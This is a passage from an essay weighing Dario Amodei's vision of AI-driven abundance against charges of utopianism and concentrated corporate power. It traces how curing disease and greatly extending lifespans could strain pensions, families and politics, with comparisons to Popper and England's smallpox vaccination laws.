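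Much of what Amodei has written contradicts the charge. He warns against the idea of companies shaping the world by themselves. He also says that people should have autonomy over their own lives, and that it would be wrong to force AI's benefits on those who refuse them. He would like everyone living under a dictator to have an uncensored AI that helps them organise against the regime. Quartz lists autocracy and the concentration of wealth among the main dangers in his January 2026 essay. Later that year he asked for laws that would let governments block his own company's models, which suggests he doesn't want to make the decisions alone.

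The charge has some merit when applied to the economic passages. If AI systems decide what to reward in people and hand out resources accordingly, people will depend on gifts, however generous. Amodei presents this as one possibility among several and wants a broad public conversation about the alternatives. But workers have won concessions in the past partly because they could strike, and he doesn't explain what bargaining power people would have in that conversation once nobody needed their work.

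Most of the autonomy in the essay is also private, with people choosing their own bodies, moods and pastimes. Altman was talking about power over the future, which people can exercise only together. Amodei's writing on that subject is mainly about what democracies should do to autocracies. His safety proposals raise the same problem on a smaller scale. When Anthropic delays the release of a new model while letting its own scientists use it, outsiders may be safer, but a private company has decided who gets to work with the most capable AI. OpenAI also decides what its customers can do with its models, so Altman can't claim that his company has avoided the problem.

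### Can small steps add up to a utopia?

Even if Amodei has hidden nothing and every cure is welcome, ending most disease and poverty within ten years would change institutions that have little to do with medicine.

Pensions are an example. Amodei expects the American programmes that pay for old people's pensions and medical care to become much easier to fund, because the balance between workers and retired people will shift. Which way it shifts depends on when people retire. Someone who starts work at 20, retires at 65 and dies at 80 works three years for every year of retirement. If they lived to 150 and retired at 65, they would work only about half a year for every year of retirement. To get back to three to one, they would have to work until 117. Rapid economic growth could pay for longer retirements, as Amodei notes. But if AI did most of the work, governments would have to raise the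 money from whoever owned the AI.

Families would change as well. If people had children at 30 and lived to 150, a baby could have a living great-great-grandmother of 120, and would not inherit from its parents until it was 120 itself. Politics would also change, because a treatment for ageing could keep dictators in power for longer. Spain, for example, became a democracy after Francisco Franco died in 1975, aged 82.

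Popper opposed change on this scale because nobody could learn from it. Regulators would test each new treatment separately, so change in medicine would be piecemeal, as he wanted. But a trial that can detect liver damage can't show what a drug will do to pensions. If incomes, jobs and lifespans all changed in the same decade, economists would struggle to tell which change had caused what.

The natural reply is that removing an evil can transform a society without anyone having a utopia in mind, and that this has happened before. For most of history, as Brennan points out, only about half of children lived to 15, and today 96% do. Vaccines, clean water and better food brought that about, and the effects went far beyond health. Parents who expected their children to survive had fewer of them, and far more people lived long enough to retire. The engineers who built sewers did not foresee the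 society that would result, but few people today would give up the results just because nobody planned them.

This is a good reply to the charge of utopianism, but most of those changes took generations, and people needed the time. In 1853 Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for babies in England and Wales. Many parents resisted, and some went to prison. Parliament didn't allow parents with a conscientious objection to refuse until 1898. Amodei foresees similar conflicts over AI's benefits, and worries that people who opt out could become a "dystopian underclass". If he is right about the pace, governments will have less than a quarter of the 45 years Parliament took to correct one vaccination law, and they will be dealing with dozens of new treatments at once.

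Some of the changes would come more slowly than the inventions. A woman who is 80 in 2036 can't turn 150 until 2106, so governments would have decades to rethink the retirement age. Regulators could also treat each change separately, approving a cancer drug as soon as it worked but taking much longer over drugs that extend healthy lives, or over screening embryos for intelligence. Curing cancer doesn't require a society to accept either, or to join a coalition. And if the critics of Amodei's timetable are right that trials will delay most cures well beyond ten years, people will have more time to adjust, though many patients will die waiting.
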